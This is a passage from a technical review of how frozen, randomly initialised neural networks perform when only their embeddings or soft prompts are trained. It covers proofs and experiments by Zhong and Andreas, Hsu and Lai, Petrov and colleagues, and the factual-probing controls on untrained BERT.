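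The parentheses task is the weakest test of the four. When Zhong and Andreas replaced attention with a plain running sum over earlier tokens, the network still scored 97.3% on parentheses, but only 26.4% on decimal addition and 17.7% on recall.

The LSTM in the table had all its weights trained, so its 53% on decimal addition does not show how a frozen random LSTM would do. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) compared frozen random Transformers and LSTMs on other tasks. They trained only the input and output layers, position embeddings and normalisation settings. On ListOps, where the task is to compute the result of nested operations on lists of digits, the Transformer scored 34.3% and a similar LSTM 16.7%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the scores were 61.7% and 43.5%. The Transformer's architecture therefore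 seems to help here, as it did with coin flips.

### Which parts need training

Zhong and Andreas then trained only some of the outer parts:

| Task | Output map only | Token and position embeddings only | Token embeddings and output map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, training pairs | 47.9% | 68.3% | 100% |
| Modular addition, new pairs | 0.4% | 1.2% | 100% |
| Recall | 17.7% | 100% | 98.5% |
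| Decimal addition | 27.3% | 100% | 48.5% |
| Parentheses | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

Training only the input side was enough for three of the tasks, with the output map left random. Training only the output map did not solve any of them. Modular addition required training both. When only one was trained, the network memorised about half or two thirds of the training pairs but did little better than guessing on new ones. A good score on the training data could therefore be mistaken for an ability to add.

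In the recall task, the successful networks used an arrangement called an induction head, which researchers often find in fully trained networks. A head in the first layer made each value attend to the marker before it, and a head in the second layer made the final marker attend to the matching value.

For modular addition, the learned embeddings of the numbers formed a circle. If each number is an angle, adding numbers means adding angles, and going past a full turn leaves the remainder. The frozen layers must still combine the two angles, but their random weights contain no information about where each number belongs on the circle, so training must have put that order into the embeddings.

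### Memorisation, stories and random circuits

To measure how much the embeddings could store, Zhong and Andreas gave each of 262,144 pairs of numbers a random answer from 512 possibilities. No rule links the pairs to their answers, so each answer takes 9 bits to store. At width 128, a fully trained network got 80.5% right and a random network with learned embeddings got 4.5%. The random network had fewer trainable parameters, but that explains only part of the gap, because it also stored fewer bits per trainable parameter (0.41, compared with 2.88 for the fully trained network).

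In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) found that the feed-forward layers matter most for this kind of memory. On the same task, freezing them reduced storage from 2.98 to 1.13 bits per trainable parameter, while freezing the query and key weights reduced it only to 2.25.

Zhong and Andreas also trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models. The best random network had a loss of 2.64 nats per token, compared with 1.35 for full training. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 7% and 26% for the correct next token. With 10 million trainable numbers, the random network did about as well as a fully trained network with 0.7 million. Adding layers did not help.

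Its stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic, but soon became repetitive and incoherent. Some of the grammar may not depend on the random layers. Networks of this type add each layer's output to its input, so a token's embedding also reaches the output map directly. Training only the embeddings and the output map is enough to learn which words tend to follow which.

Bogoychev (2020), in *Not all parameters are born equal*, had found a similar gap in language modelling, about 1.26 nats per token. Training only the embeddings failed almost completely on Turkish–English translation, scoring 4.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 24.3 for full training. Bogoychev used a single matrix for the input embeddings and the output map, which leaves less freedom than training them separately.

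Zhong and Andreas also directly tested whether these networks are limited by the number of dimensions a task needs. They generated small three-layer Transformers with random weights as targets, and trained the embeddings of other random Transformers to imitate the targets' output. The imitation got sharply worse as the targets' width rose from 12 to 16 to 32.

### Subspace selection

Zhong and Andreas explain these results by what they call subspace selection. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by combining a few chosen directions. Their account goes roughly like this:

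1. The random layers respond differently to different directions in the 1,024-dimensional space.
2. Training moves the token vectors into a few directions where the layers' responses are useful for the task.
3. The network's activity stays largely within a few directions, so the frozen layers behave like a much smaller network.
4. The output map reads the answer from the directions in which it appears.

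A simplified attention head shows how this could work. Its score for two positions with vectors xᵢ and xⱼ is xᵢᵀWxⱼ, where the matrix W combines the random query and key weights. Suppose that all the vectors are combinations of k directions. They can then be written as x = Pz, where P has k columns and z is a list of k numbers. The score becomes

zᵢᵀ (PᵀWP) zⱼ

The head now behaves as if its weights were the small k × k matrix PᵀWP. W is fixed, but training can choose P. When k = 1, for example, P is a single direction and PᵀWP is a single number. Some directions make this number positive, so tokens with similar values attend to each other more, and others make it negative. A few useful directions are easy to find in a large random matrix. A task that needs many directions is harder, because they all have to work together and the first layer's output also has to suit the second layer.

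The algorithmic tasks need few dimensions. For parentheses, a network can count each opening parenthesis as +1 and each closing one as −1, and average them with uniform attention. The sequence is balanced if the running total ends at zero and never goes below it. Zhong and Andreas sketch similar solutions for the other three tasks, each using a fixed number of dimensions regardless of the network's size. Memorizing random facts and modeling natural language have no such compact solution.

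The measured activity partly supports this account. If the variation were spread evenly across all 1,024 directions, any ten would account for about 1% of it. In the random network trained on modular addition, the top ten accounted for 73% at the embedding and 45% after the second layer, compared with 42% and 14% in the fully trained network. The ten most variable neurons accounted for only about 3%, so the computation was not confined to a few neurons. On recall, however, the fully trained network's activity was more concentrated, with 84% of the variation in ten directions after the first layer, compared with 30% in the random network.

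Dong and colleagues offer rank collapse as another explanation. Vectors for different tokens become more similar as they pass through more random layers, so the activity ends up in few dimensions whether or not that helps. In their tests, a random Transformer with learned embeddings scored 100% on decimal addition with two layers but only 23.5% with eight. Rank collapse explains well why depth hurts, but it explains the two-layer results less well, because on modular addition the activity is most concentrated at the embedding, before any random layer has acted on it.

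### How far "a choice of encoding" stretches

When embedding training succeeds, Zhong and Andreas infer that "the randomly initialized model can already perform the target task", given a suitable encoding of inputs and outputs. This is weaker evidence of the model's own capability when the encoding can do more of the task.

In *Fixed Universal Transformers*, Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) prove that a wide enough random Transformer with only attention layers can, with probability 1, exactly reproduce any smaller Transformer with the same number of layers and heads. The random weights are the same for every target. Only the embedding changes, and it encodes the target's weights. If an ability counts as present whenever some embedding can produce it, the random network already has every ability that any of these smaller networks could learn. It has them only in the sense that a computer can already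 do anything it could be programmed to do.

The required width grows with depth, roughly as Hᴸ for L layers with H > 1 heads each. The theorem extends to some feed-forward layers but not to standard layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors and is used in Zhong and Andreas's networks. It also does not guarantee that training will find the right embedding. On a task that requires two lookups in a row, Liu and colleagues' random attention-only network scored 30.5%, compared with 20% for guessing. Adding layer normalisation and connections that carry each layer's input forward raised the score to 85.7%.

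*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that matching a network's activations to an algorithm's steps is uninformative about the network if any non-linear map may translate between them. Under weak assumptions, such maps can match every network to every algorithm. The paper also reports near-perfect matches in language models with random weights.

Zhong and Andreas's encoding is far more limited. It represents each token as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position, regardless of the other tokens. When the network adds 39 and 71, no embedding contains both the 9 and the 1, so the frozen layers have to combine the digits and work out the carry. The embeddings also can't hold a table of all the answers. At 0.41 bits per trainable number, the rate in the memorisation test, they would store about 43,000 bits, which is far too little for a table of ten-digit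 sums but easily enough for a short addition program.

The results therefore show that random layers can combine inputs as these tasks require, but not that a random network contains an adder any more than it contains many other programs. Training the embeddings selected one of these programs and supplied the structure of the task, such as the arrangement of numbers in a circle.

### Earlier work with frozen random networks

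Researchers have used frozen random networks since at least the early 2000s, usually training only the output map. Reservoir computing, which Herbert Jaeger and Wolfgang Maass helped to develop, does this with recurrent networks. The Transformer equivalent was the least successful of Zhong and Andreas's variants. Lu and colleagues also trained only the output map of 12-layer Transformers on ListOps. A network pretrained on language reached 33% accuracy, while a random one reached 17%.

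Random features work in a similar way. In 2007, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht passed data through fixed random functions and fitted a simple model to the results. Two years later, Kevin Jarrett and colleagues found that features from a one-layer image network with random weights could work about as well as those from a fully trained one. A large random layer produces so many combinations of its inputs that some are likely to be useful, and only the output layer needs training, to select them.

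Pruning deletes weights instead. Several groups found that large random networks contain smaller ones that, with their weights unchanged, perform about as well as a trained network. This work grew out of the lottery ticket hypothesis of Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin, who looked for small subnetworks that train well by themselves. The search for an untrained subnetwork also uses training data to decide which weights to keep, so it may supply much of the ability.

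### Repurposing untrained image classifiers

The closest early parallel to a soft prefix comes from image recognition. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) repurposed classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to recognise handwritten digits. They put each digit in the middle of a larger image and trained the surrounding pixels, which were the same for every digit. They assigned the ten digits to the first ten ImageNet labels, so the output map needed no training.

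With trained classifiers, this worked for 95–98% of the test digits. With random weights, five of the six networks scored between 10% and 45%, and the sixth reached 93%. Guessing gives about 10%. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the original training matters, but also suggested that the random weights may simply have been badly scaled.

Englert and Lazić (2022) followed this up in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*. The classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which use averages recorded during training to keep signals at a sensible scale. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so these layers do nothing. To set the averages without training any weights, they fed 50 images of random noise through each network. They also blended each digit with the learned image instead of placing the learned image around it as a frame.

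| Untrained network | Elsayed and colleagues | Englert and Lazić |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 45.4% | 90.2% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 93.3% | 88.8% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 17.6% | 90.9% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 10.3% | 72.0% |

The two experiments differ in more than normalisation, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to it. Still, most of the earlier failures were clearly not due to the lack of training alone. If the random copy used as a control has badly scaled weights, it may fail because of them, and an evaluator would then underestimate how much tuning can supply. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that giving a Transformer's random weights the same average and spread as trained ones in each layer raised accuracy on a memory task from 75.8% to 100%, though it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10.

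Englert and Lazić also prove that a learned input can make a random two-layer network solve a simple classification task. Some neurons in the first layer happen to push the output towards the right answer, and others push it the wrong way. If the layer has no more neurons than the input has dimensions, a single fixed added input can shift each neuron by any chosen amount. It can leave the helpful neurons alone and lower the others so far that they mostly switch off, which prunes the network without deleting any weights.

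### Frozen random attention in language models

Dong and colleagues froze much less of the network. They kept the query and key weights random but trained the values, feed-forward layers and embeddings. The resulting language model's loss was close to that of a fully trained one, at 3.07 versus 2.78 on Wikipedia text and 3.16 versus 3.05 on educational web pages. It also formed induction heads and scored 97% on a recall task. The trained parts can shape the vectors that the random query and key weights act on, so the model can still learn where to attend.

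When Dong and colleagues instead fixed the attention pattern so that it no longer depended on the input, recall fell to 11% and the loss on Wikipedia text rose to 3.73. Language modelling seems to need attention that depends on the input, but not necessarily trained query and key weights. These results provide little evidence about untrained networks as a whole, because most of the model was trained. In the memorisation experiment, for instance, the frozen queries and keys made up only 8% of the weights.

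*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compares six frozen layers from Gemma 4 31B, a Google language model, with six frozen, randomly initialized Transformer layers of the same width. The random layers did worse on copying and addition. On a task based on a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule, their training loss stayed at the level of guessing for 50,000 steps. The architecture alone was therefore not enough to match Gemma's layers, although the experiment used only two sets of random weights and one standard way of scaling them.

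## A proof that a prompt can steer a random attention layer

Unlike Zhong and Andreas, who trained the embeddings of random Transformers, Hsu and Lai calculated a soft prompt directly from labelled data and a network's random weights, without any training. Their network has a single attention layer with weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They proved that, with probability 1, such a network can approximate any Hölder function on a compact manifold to any accuracy, if it is given the right prompt and the prompt is long enough.

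If two inputs to a Hölder function are a distance r apart, its values differ by at most L × r^α, for some fixed L and an exponent α between 0 and 1, so the function cannot jump. A compact manifold is a smooth, bounded shape such as a circle or the surface of a sphere. Its dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, which is two for a sphere's surface.

The proof gives an explicit recipe for the prompt, so one can see what the prompt contributes and what the network does.

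### Estimating a function from known values nearby

Suppose a function has known values y₁, …, yₙ at the points x₁, …, xₙ, and we want to estimate its value at a new point x, the query. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which dates from 1964, takes a weighted average of the known values in which nearer points count more:

estimate = (w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ), where wᵢ = exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2h²)

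The bandwidth h sets how quickly the weights fall with distance.

Attention also exponentiates scores and divides by their total. To match the two, Hsu and Lai expand the square:

−|x − xᵢ|² / 2h² = −|x|² / 2h² + x·xᵢ / h² − |xᵢ|² / 2h²

The first term on the right is the same for every known point, so it cancels when we divide by the total. The score that remains is

x·xᵢ / h² − |xᵢ|² / 2h²

which is linear in x, and an attention head can compute a score of this form.

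For example, suppose the known values are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, the bandwidth is 0.5 and the query is 0.25. The score is 0 for the first point and 0.25/0.25 − 1/0.5 = −1 for the second. Exponentiating the scores gives weights of 1 and 0.368, so the estimate is 0.368/1.368, or 0.269. The estimator smooths the data, so at x = 0 it gives 0.119 instead of the known value of 0. A bandwidth of 0.25 would reduce this to 0.0003, but the estimate would rise much more steeply halfway between the two points.

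### Writing a data point into a prompt vector

Hsu and Lai use a network with one attention head and no feed-forward part. Its input is the prompt vectors followed by a single query. In the simpler of their two versions, the network encodes the query x as the vector (x, 1, 0, …, 0), and its answer is the last number of the attention output at the query's position. The query, key and value matrices are random.

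If x is a single number, only three lists of random weights matter. Call them a, b and c. The first two are rows of the product of the query and key matrices, and c is the last column of the value matrix. For a prompt vector p, the network computes

score = x(a·p) + b·p

value = c·p

For p to act as the data point (xᵢ, yᵢ), it must satisfy three linear equations:

a·p = xᵢ / h²

b·p = −xᵢ² / 2h² + β

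c·p = yᵢ

The constant β is the same for every prompt vector, so it does not affect their weights relative to each other. In the example, the right-hand sides are:

| Data point | a·p | b·p | c·p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 0 at x = 0 | 0 | β | 0 |
| Value 1 at x = 1 | 4 | −2 + β | 1 |

Suppose the network has the smallest possible width, three, and the weights happen to be a = (1, −1, 0), b = (0, 1, 1) and c = (1, 2, 0). With β = 5, the equations give the prompt vectors (0, 0, 5) and (3, −1, 4). At the query 0.25, their scores are 5 and 4, which differ by 1, as the estimator requires.

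An input with d coordinates gives d + 2 equations for each prompt vector. If the network is wide enough to have more unknowns than equations, there are many solutions, and Hsu and Lai choose the shortest vector.

The query also attends to itself, which adds a term that the estimator does not have. In the example, the query's score with itself is about 0.81 and its value is 2.25. With β = 0, this would pull the output from 0.269 up to 1.50. The constant β multiplies the weight of every prompt vector by e^β without changing the query's own weight, so a larger β reduces the effect of the extra term. The output is 0.291 with β = 5, and 0.269 again with β = 10.

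### Why random weights are good enough

The equations have a solution for every data point if a, b and c are linearly independent, that is, if none of them is a combination of the others. If c equaled a, for instance, a prompt vector's value would depend on its location, and no vector could store the value 1 at x = 0.

Random weights meet this condition with probability 1. A square matrix of independent Gaussian numbers is invertible unless its determinant is zero, which has probability 0, so the key matrix is invertible. The relevant rows of the query matrix are linearly independent for a similar reason, and multiplying them by an invertible matrix keeps them so. The list c comes from a separate draw, so it has probability 0 of lying in the plane that a and b span.

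The condition does not depend on the target function or require the weights to be random. Hsu and Lai first prove the result for any fixed weights that satisfy the condition, including trained ones. They then extend the result to a second version in which the embedding and the final read-out are also random.

### Accuracy and the size of the prompt

A longer prompt holds more data points, which allows a smaller bandwidth. With suitable choices of h and β, the expected squared error shrinks at least as fast as

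n^(−2α / (2α + d))

up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of prompt vectors and d is the dimension of the manifold. When the known values are noisy, no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, apart from those factors.

The rate depends heavily on dimension. With α = 1 on the two-dimensional surface of a sphere, the rate is n^(−1/2), so halving the squared error takes four times as many prompt vectors. In ten dimensions, halving it takes 64 times as many.

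The vectors also get longer, because both β and 1/h² grow with n. On the sphere, their length grows roughly with the square root of n. For 256 points on a sphere of radius 1, Hsu and Lai's formula sets β to at least 24, which multiplies the weight of the prompt relative to the query by about 26 billion. A wider network needs shorter vectors at first, but in the fully random version extra width also strengthens the query's attention to itself, so β has to rise and the vectors eventually lengthen again.

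Gradient descent can also produce large prompts. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) tuned a soft prompt for the language model LLaMA 7B on a SuperGLUE task. The prompt's norm, a measure of its overall size, kept rising until the loss levelled off.

### Calculated prompts and tuned prompts

Hsu and Lai tested the construction on a smooth function on the surface of a sphere, with random noise of up to 1 in either direction added to the known values. The networks had a width of 256, and each experiment used ten random seeds. They compared the calculated prompts with prompts and weights that they trained by gradient descent:

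| Method | Fixed embedding and read-out | Everything random |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated prompt, random weights | almost identical to the estimator | almost identical to the estimator |
| Tuned prompt, random weights | error fell slightly faster with n | learned nothing useful |
| No prompt, trained weights | squared error stayed near 1 | squared error stayed near 1 |
| Random prompt, trained weights | error fell at least as fast as with a tuned prompt | learned nothing useful |

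Without a prompt, the query can attend only to itself. The head then gives it a weight of 1 whatever the query and key weights are, and the network can compute only an affine function (a linear one plus a constant). Even a random prompt gives the query other tokens to attend to, so the trained weights can change how attention is distributed.

The failures in the last column matter most to anyone who tunes prompts on random networks. Hsu and Lai had calculated a good prompt for each of these networks, but gradient descent did not find one. They attribute this to the scale of the weights, which made the attention scores too large for gradient methods. The badly scaled image classifiers of Elsayed and colleagues may have failed for a similar reason.

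### Where the function is stored

Each calculated prompt vector holds one labelled data point, and anyone who knows the weights can read it back. Multiplying (3, −1, 4) by a, b and c gives 4, 3 and 1. The first number times h² is the location, x = 1, and the last is the known value, 1. "Training-free" in the paper's title means the method takes no gradient steps, but the data still enter through the equations.

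The network compares the query with the stored points and averages their values, weighted by similarity. It holds no information about the particular function, and a different prompt makes the same network approximate a different function. The prompt works only with the weights that Hsu and Lai calculated it for. Swapping a and b in the example makes the same two vectors produce 0.98 instead of 0.291 at the query 0.25.

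In this construction, the general procedure fairly clearly comes from the attention layer, and everything specific to the task comes from the prompt. A tuned prompt need not be organised this way. In the version with the fixed embedding, tuned prompts improved slightly faster than calculated ones as they got longer, so gradient descent may have found a more compact code.

### What a prefix cannot change

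Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, reach a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. They prove that a prefix does not change an attention head's relative attention among the content tokens (those after the prefix), as was also true in the coin-flip network. They infer that prefixes can elicit skills a model already has but cannot teach it a task that needs new attention patterns.

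Let tᵢ be the head's output at position i without a prefix, and let V be its value matrix. Now add prefix vectors s₁, …, sₙ, and let αᵢⱼ be the share of attention that position i gives to sⱼ. The new output is

αᵢ₁Vs₁ + … + αᵢₙVsₙ + (1 − αᵢ₁ − … − αᵢₙ) tᵢ

The term tᵢ contains the relative attention among the content tokens, and the prefix can only scale this term down. With a single prefix vector, the added part always points in the direction of Vs₁, and only its size varies.

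Hsu and Lai's network obeys the same formula. Its only content token is the query, so the prompt has no division of attention among content tokens to change. The shift β makes the last term negligible. Each Vsⱼ contributes a known value yⱼ to the answer, and the shares αᵢⱼ depend on the query. The part that Petrov and colleagues describe as a bias therefore varies with the query, and with enough prompt vectors it can approximate any Hölder function. Petrov's doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), reconciles the limit with an earlier universality proof in the same way. That proof relies on how the input attends to the prompt rather than to itself.

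Tuned prefixes may make little use of this freedom in practice. Petrov and colleagues found that attention over the prefix positions stayed nearly constant across inputs, whereas a lookup like Hsu and Lai's requires that attention to vary sharply with the input.

### Sorting and counting with a prefix

Petrov and colleagues tested their account on small Transformers they had trained themselves, so they knew which tasks were in each network's training data. One network learned to sort ten digits in ascending order. They trained the others on four tasks in equal proportions: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every number, and adding two to every number.

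| Seen in training | Target | Tuned prefix | Tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending sort (1 layer) | descending sort | 0% | 85% |
| Four tasks (1 layer) | any one of the four | 90–98% | high |
| Four tasks (40 layers) | ascending sort, then add one | 93% | not given |
| Four tasks (40 layers) | replace each number by its count | 1% | not given |
| Four tasks (4 layers) | replace each number by its count | 0% | 92% |

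The network that had learned only ascending order attended to the smallest digits first, and a prefix could not make it attend to the largest first. The one-layer network trained on four tasks had heads for both directions, so the prefix only had to select one. In the last row, a LoRA update with the same number of trainable parameters as the prefix learned the counting task.

The formula does not fully explain the failures in the deeper networks, where a prefix can also affect attention in later layers. Petrov and colleagues argue that this effect is more limited than that of weight tuning, but the zeros come from gradient descent, which may have missed a suitable prefix.

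Petrov and colleagues also discuss an exception. If the weights are designed for it, a single soft vector can specify any mapping from one input token to one output token by listing the output for each input. With ten possible tokens there are 10¹⁰ such mappings, and a hard token could select at most ten of them. Petrov and colleagues doubt that Transformers work this way in practice, since models normally train on tokens rather than lookup tables. But Hsu and Lai show that almost every random attention layer of their type can act as a smooth lookup table. Success with a prefix is therefore weaker evidence of an existing skill than the sorting experiments alone would suggest.

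### Universality with specially chosen weights

Earlier proofs showed that prompts can make a fixed Transformer approximate a wide range of functions, but they used weights chosen for that purpose. For example, Wang and colleagues round the inputs and outputs to a grid, so only finitely many functions are possible. They then build a network that contains all of these functions and uses the prompt to select one.

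The index has to carry as much information as the prompt in Hsu and Lai's construction, even though the functions are now in the weights, because a network that contains every function contributes no information about which one is wanted. With ten possible inputs and ten possible outputs, there are 10¹⁰ functions, so an index needs ten decimal digits, as many as it takes to write down the ten outputs directly.

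Petrov objects that the network in this proof has to change to become more precise. Petrov, Torr and Bibi later proved that a single attention head with fixed weights can approximate any smooth function on a hypersphere (a sphere in any number of dimensions), and that only the prompt has to grow for more precision. Petrov had set out to prove the opposite by looking for two functions that no single Transformer could produce under different prompts.

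The thesis also covers recurrent networks, including LSTMs. Petrov and colleagues wrote a small programming language that compiles into network weights, and used it to build recurrent networks that prompts can steer just as generally. The architecture therefore allows such steering, and the near-total failure of soft prompts on the random LSTM in the coin-flip experiments apparently came from its random weights.

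### How much a prompt can memorise

Hsu and Lai use one prompt vector per data point and leave open whether fewer would do. Results on memorisation give some idea of the possible savings, though they concern different networks:

- Wang and colleagues prove that for any single-layer Transformer there are datasets of n examples that need at least n prompt vectors.
- Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, prove that the number of separate items a Transformer can memorise through a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length.
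- Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*, prove that one layer with one head is enough for universality. They also show that memorising arbitrary datasets with such a network can take a number of prompt vectors that grows exponentially with the size of the input and the precision.
- Wang and Lin prove that a Transformer of constant size can memorise n input–output pairs with a prompt whose length grows only as √(nN), up to logarithmic factors, where N is the length of a sequence.

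The last result seems to conflict with the number of pairs growing in proportion to prompt length, since here a prompt twice as long holds four times as many pairs. The difference may arise because Wang and Lin's bound is part of a trade-off between prompt length and the number of steps in which the network generates output. Their experiments on randomly initialised Transformers also showed that shorter prompts suffice when the data have a simple (low-rank) structure.

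### Fixed functions and adaptation to a sequence

Hsu and Lai's theorem concerns functions of a single query. A coin predictor has to respond to a whole sequence, and a one-layer network cannot do this by looking up answers in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two inputs that begin with different tokens but end in the same one, and that require different outputs at the last position. Because the last token is the same, it divides its attention among the prompt vectors in the same proportions for both inputs, so the prompt adds a vector in the same direction each time. For a given attention layer, under mild conditions, they construct a pair of such examples that no prompt of any length can fit. In their experiments, lengthening the prompt beyond a certain point did not reduce the error, while a rank-2 LoRA update to the feed-forward layer brought it almost to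 zero.

The coin-flip Transformer has the same constraint. If the tenth flip is heads, the network forms the same queries at that position whether the earlier flips included one heads or nine. In each attention head, the prefix therefore adds a vector in the same direction for both histories. Information about the earlier flips can come only from the network's own average over them and from how attention is split between them and the prefix. The six tuned vectors of Genewein and colleagues must therefore work by changing how the network processes the flips, not by storing a table of answers.

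One could avoid the constraint by presenting all 50 flips as a single query, with 1 for heads and −1 for tails. Every sequence would then be a point on a 49-dimensional sphere, so the theorem would apply. But at the rate the theorem guarantees, halving the squared error would take about 47 million times as many prompt vectors.

The theorem also does not show that gradient descent will find a good prompt, and in Hsu and Lai's own experiments it failed to do so for some networks. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a survey, raises the same point about the earlier proof for a single attention head, which included no optimisation experiments. Petrov adds that these proofs ignore limits on numerical precision, and that some of the constructions depend on very large inputs, which the normalisation layers in real Transformers restrict. In the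 coin-flip experiments, gradient descent did find a useful prefix for a random Transformer, but on a kind of task that Hsu and Lai's construction does not cover.

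## Factual probing with an untrained BERT: recall or learning

Hsu and Lai calculated their prompts from data, so their contents are easy to see. With a prompt tuned on a language model, a correct answer may come from either the prompt or the model. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tried to separate the two for BERT, an early Google language model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. (This Zhong is not Andreas's co-author.) With tuned soft prompts, BERT answered 48.6% of a large set of factual questions correctly, 6.4 percentage points more than with the best earlier prompts. But the same tuning made an untrained BERT with random weights answer about a sixth of the questions correctly.

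### The LAMA questions and the tuned prompts

The questions came from LAMA, a benchmark that Fabio Petroni and colleagues introduced in 2019. The part that Zhong and colleagues used has 34,039 facts covering 41 relations, such as place of birth and native language. Each question is a sentence with one word missing, such as "Dante was born in ___" (Florence). BERT answers correctly if it gives the missing word the highest probability.

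LAMA comes with one hand-written sentence per relation and no training data. BERT scores 31.1% with these sentences. Petroni and colleagues regarded such scores as a lower bound on what BERT knows, because a different wording might bring out more. Other researchers then searched for better wordings using a separate set of facts. The most successful method, AutoPrompt, used gradients to choose words from BERT's vocabulary and reached 42.2%, though its prompts are often gibberish.

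Zhong and colleagues replaced the words with tuned vectors of 768 numbers each. The simplest version placed five vectors between the subject and the blank. The best version started from the embeddings of the hand-written words and kept their positions. Their positions mean the vectors are not strictly a prefix, but the method is otherwise the same, with all of BERT's weights frozen. For each relation, Zhong and colleagues tuned on 800 facts and checked progress on another 200. None of these 1,000 facts appear in LAMA.

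If the tuning facts only show BERT what kind of answer to give, then BERT knows at least 48.6% of the facts. This assumption seems natural, because learning that Dante was born in Florence should not help anyone guess where John Donne was born.

### Guessing from other facts

The tuning facts also help predict LAMA's answers. Antarctica is the right answer to 72% of LAMA's questions about continents, and French to 60% of those about native languages. A program that always gives the most common answer in the tuning facts for each type of question scores 17.3% on LAMA overall. A simple classifier that also uses the words in the subject's name scores 24.6%. It can infer that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala, and that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

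Zhong and colleagues used two controls to test whether tuned prompts exploit such patterns. In the random-model control, they randomised all of BERT's weights before tuning the prompt. In the random-embeddings control, they randomised only the word embeddings and kept the trained layers. BERT also uses these embeddings to produce its answers, so this scrambled the output too. They included the second control because a completely random network is harder to tune, which means the first control might understate what a prompt can learn.

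Averaging their results over the 41 relations gives:

| Method | Trained BERT | Random embeddings | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned words (AutoPrompt) | 42.2% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Tuned vectors | 48.6% | 20.3% | 16.6% |
| Tuning all the weights | not given | 25.8% | 21.0% |

The most common answer accounts for 15.9 of the random model's 16.6 points. Giving that answer is much easier for a random network than predicting coin flips, because the tuned vectors only have to push the output towards one word, whatever the subject is. The main exception was the languages a person speaks, where the random model answered English for some people and French for others, and got 25.3% right. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it was using people's names or mixing the two answers more or less at random.

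The averages hide large differences between relations:

| Relation | Trained BERT, hand-written prompt | Trained BERT, tuned vectors | Untrained BERT, tuned vectors | Untrained BERT, all weights tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 62.1% | 61.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Manufacturer | 85.5% | 87.3% | 8.9% | 70.2% |
| Continent | 25.4% | 86.3% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| Position in a sports team | 0.5% | 44.0% | 41.7% | 41.7% |

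BERT clearly learned capitals before any tuning. For positions in a team, the untrained network does almost as well as the trained one by always giving the same answer, so the trained network's score with tuned vectors is little evidence of hidden knowledge. For manufacturers, the untrained control underestimates how much can be learned from the tuning facts. An untrained BERT scores only 8.9% when just the prompt is tuned, but 70.2% when all its weights are tuned on the same facts.

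### Comparing a trained network with an untrained copy

In a random-network control, an untrained copy of the network gets the same tuning. If the copy scores nearly as well as the trained network, the trained network's score is weak evidence that it had learned the task. If the copy scores much worse, training made a difference, but the gap does not measure how much the trained network knew before tuning.

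Suppose an evaluator asks for the native languages of 100 people, 40 of whom are French speakers. After tuning, the trained network gets 70 right. The untrained copy always answers French and gets 40 right. Subtracting gives 30, which could be wrong in either direction:

- The trained network may have known 50 of the answers all along, including 20 of the French speakers. If tuning made it answer French whenever it did not know, it would pick up the other 20 French speakers and reach 70. Subtraction then understates its knowledge.
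- The trained network may have known only 10 of the answers. During tuning, it may have learned to guess languages from names, with the help of a sense of spelling that the untrained copy lacks, and got another 60 right. Subtraction then overstates its knowledge.

In the first case, the evaluator could use the standard correction for guessing, (70 − 40) / (100 − 40), which gives the correct figure of 50%. The correction assumes that the network either has stored the answer or outputs French by default, so it would increase the error in the second case.

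With AutoPrompt, a trained network made more use of the tuning data than a random one. AutoPrompt scored zero on the random model, so subtracting that score would attribute all of its 42.2% on the trained BERT to BERT's knowledge. Yet for six relations, its prompts made BERT give the most common answer more than 95% of the time. For the position a person held, BERT answered "bishop" every time. The prompts had evidently conveyed the most common answer, which they could not do with a network that did not respond to their words.

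Even a small change of wording can push BERT toward one answer. For the same relation, an earlier method that chose among ordinary sentences added "a" before the blank. BERT then answered "bishop" for 50.9% of the people instead of 9.5%, although only 27.3% of them were bishops.

### Easy and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues looked at which questions each method got right instead of subtracting scores. They called a fact easy if any of three models could predict it from the tuning data: the classifier that uses names, a fully tuned BERT that started with random embeddings, or a fully tuned BERT that started with all its weights random. They called the rest hard.

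| Prompt | All 34,039 facts | 10,546 easy facts | 23,493 hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Selected from ordinary sentences | 34.1% | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| Tuned words (AutoPrompt) | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| Tuned vectors | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

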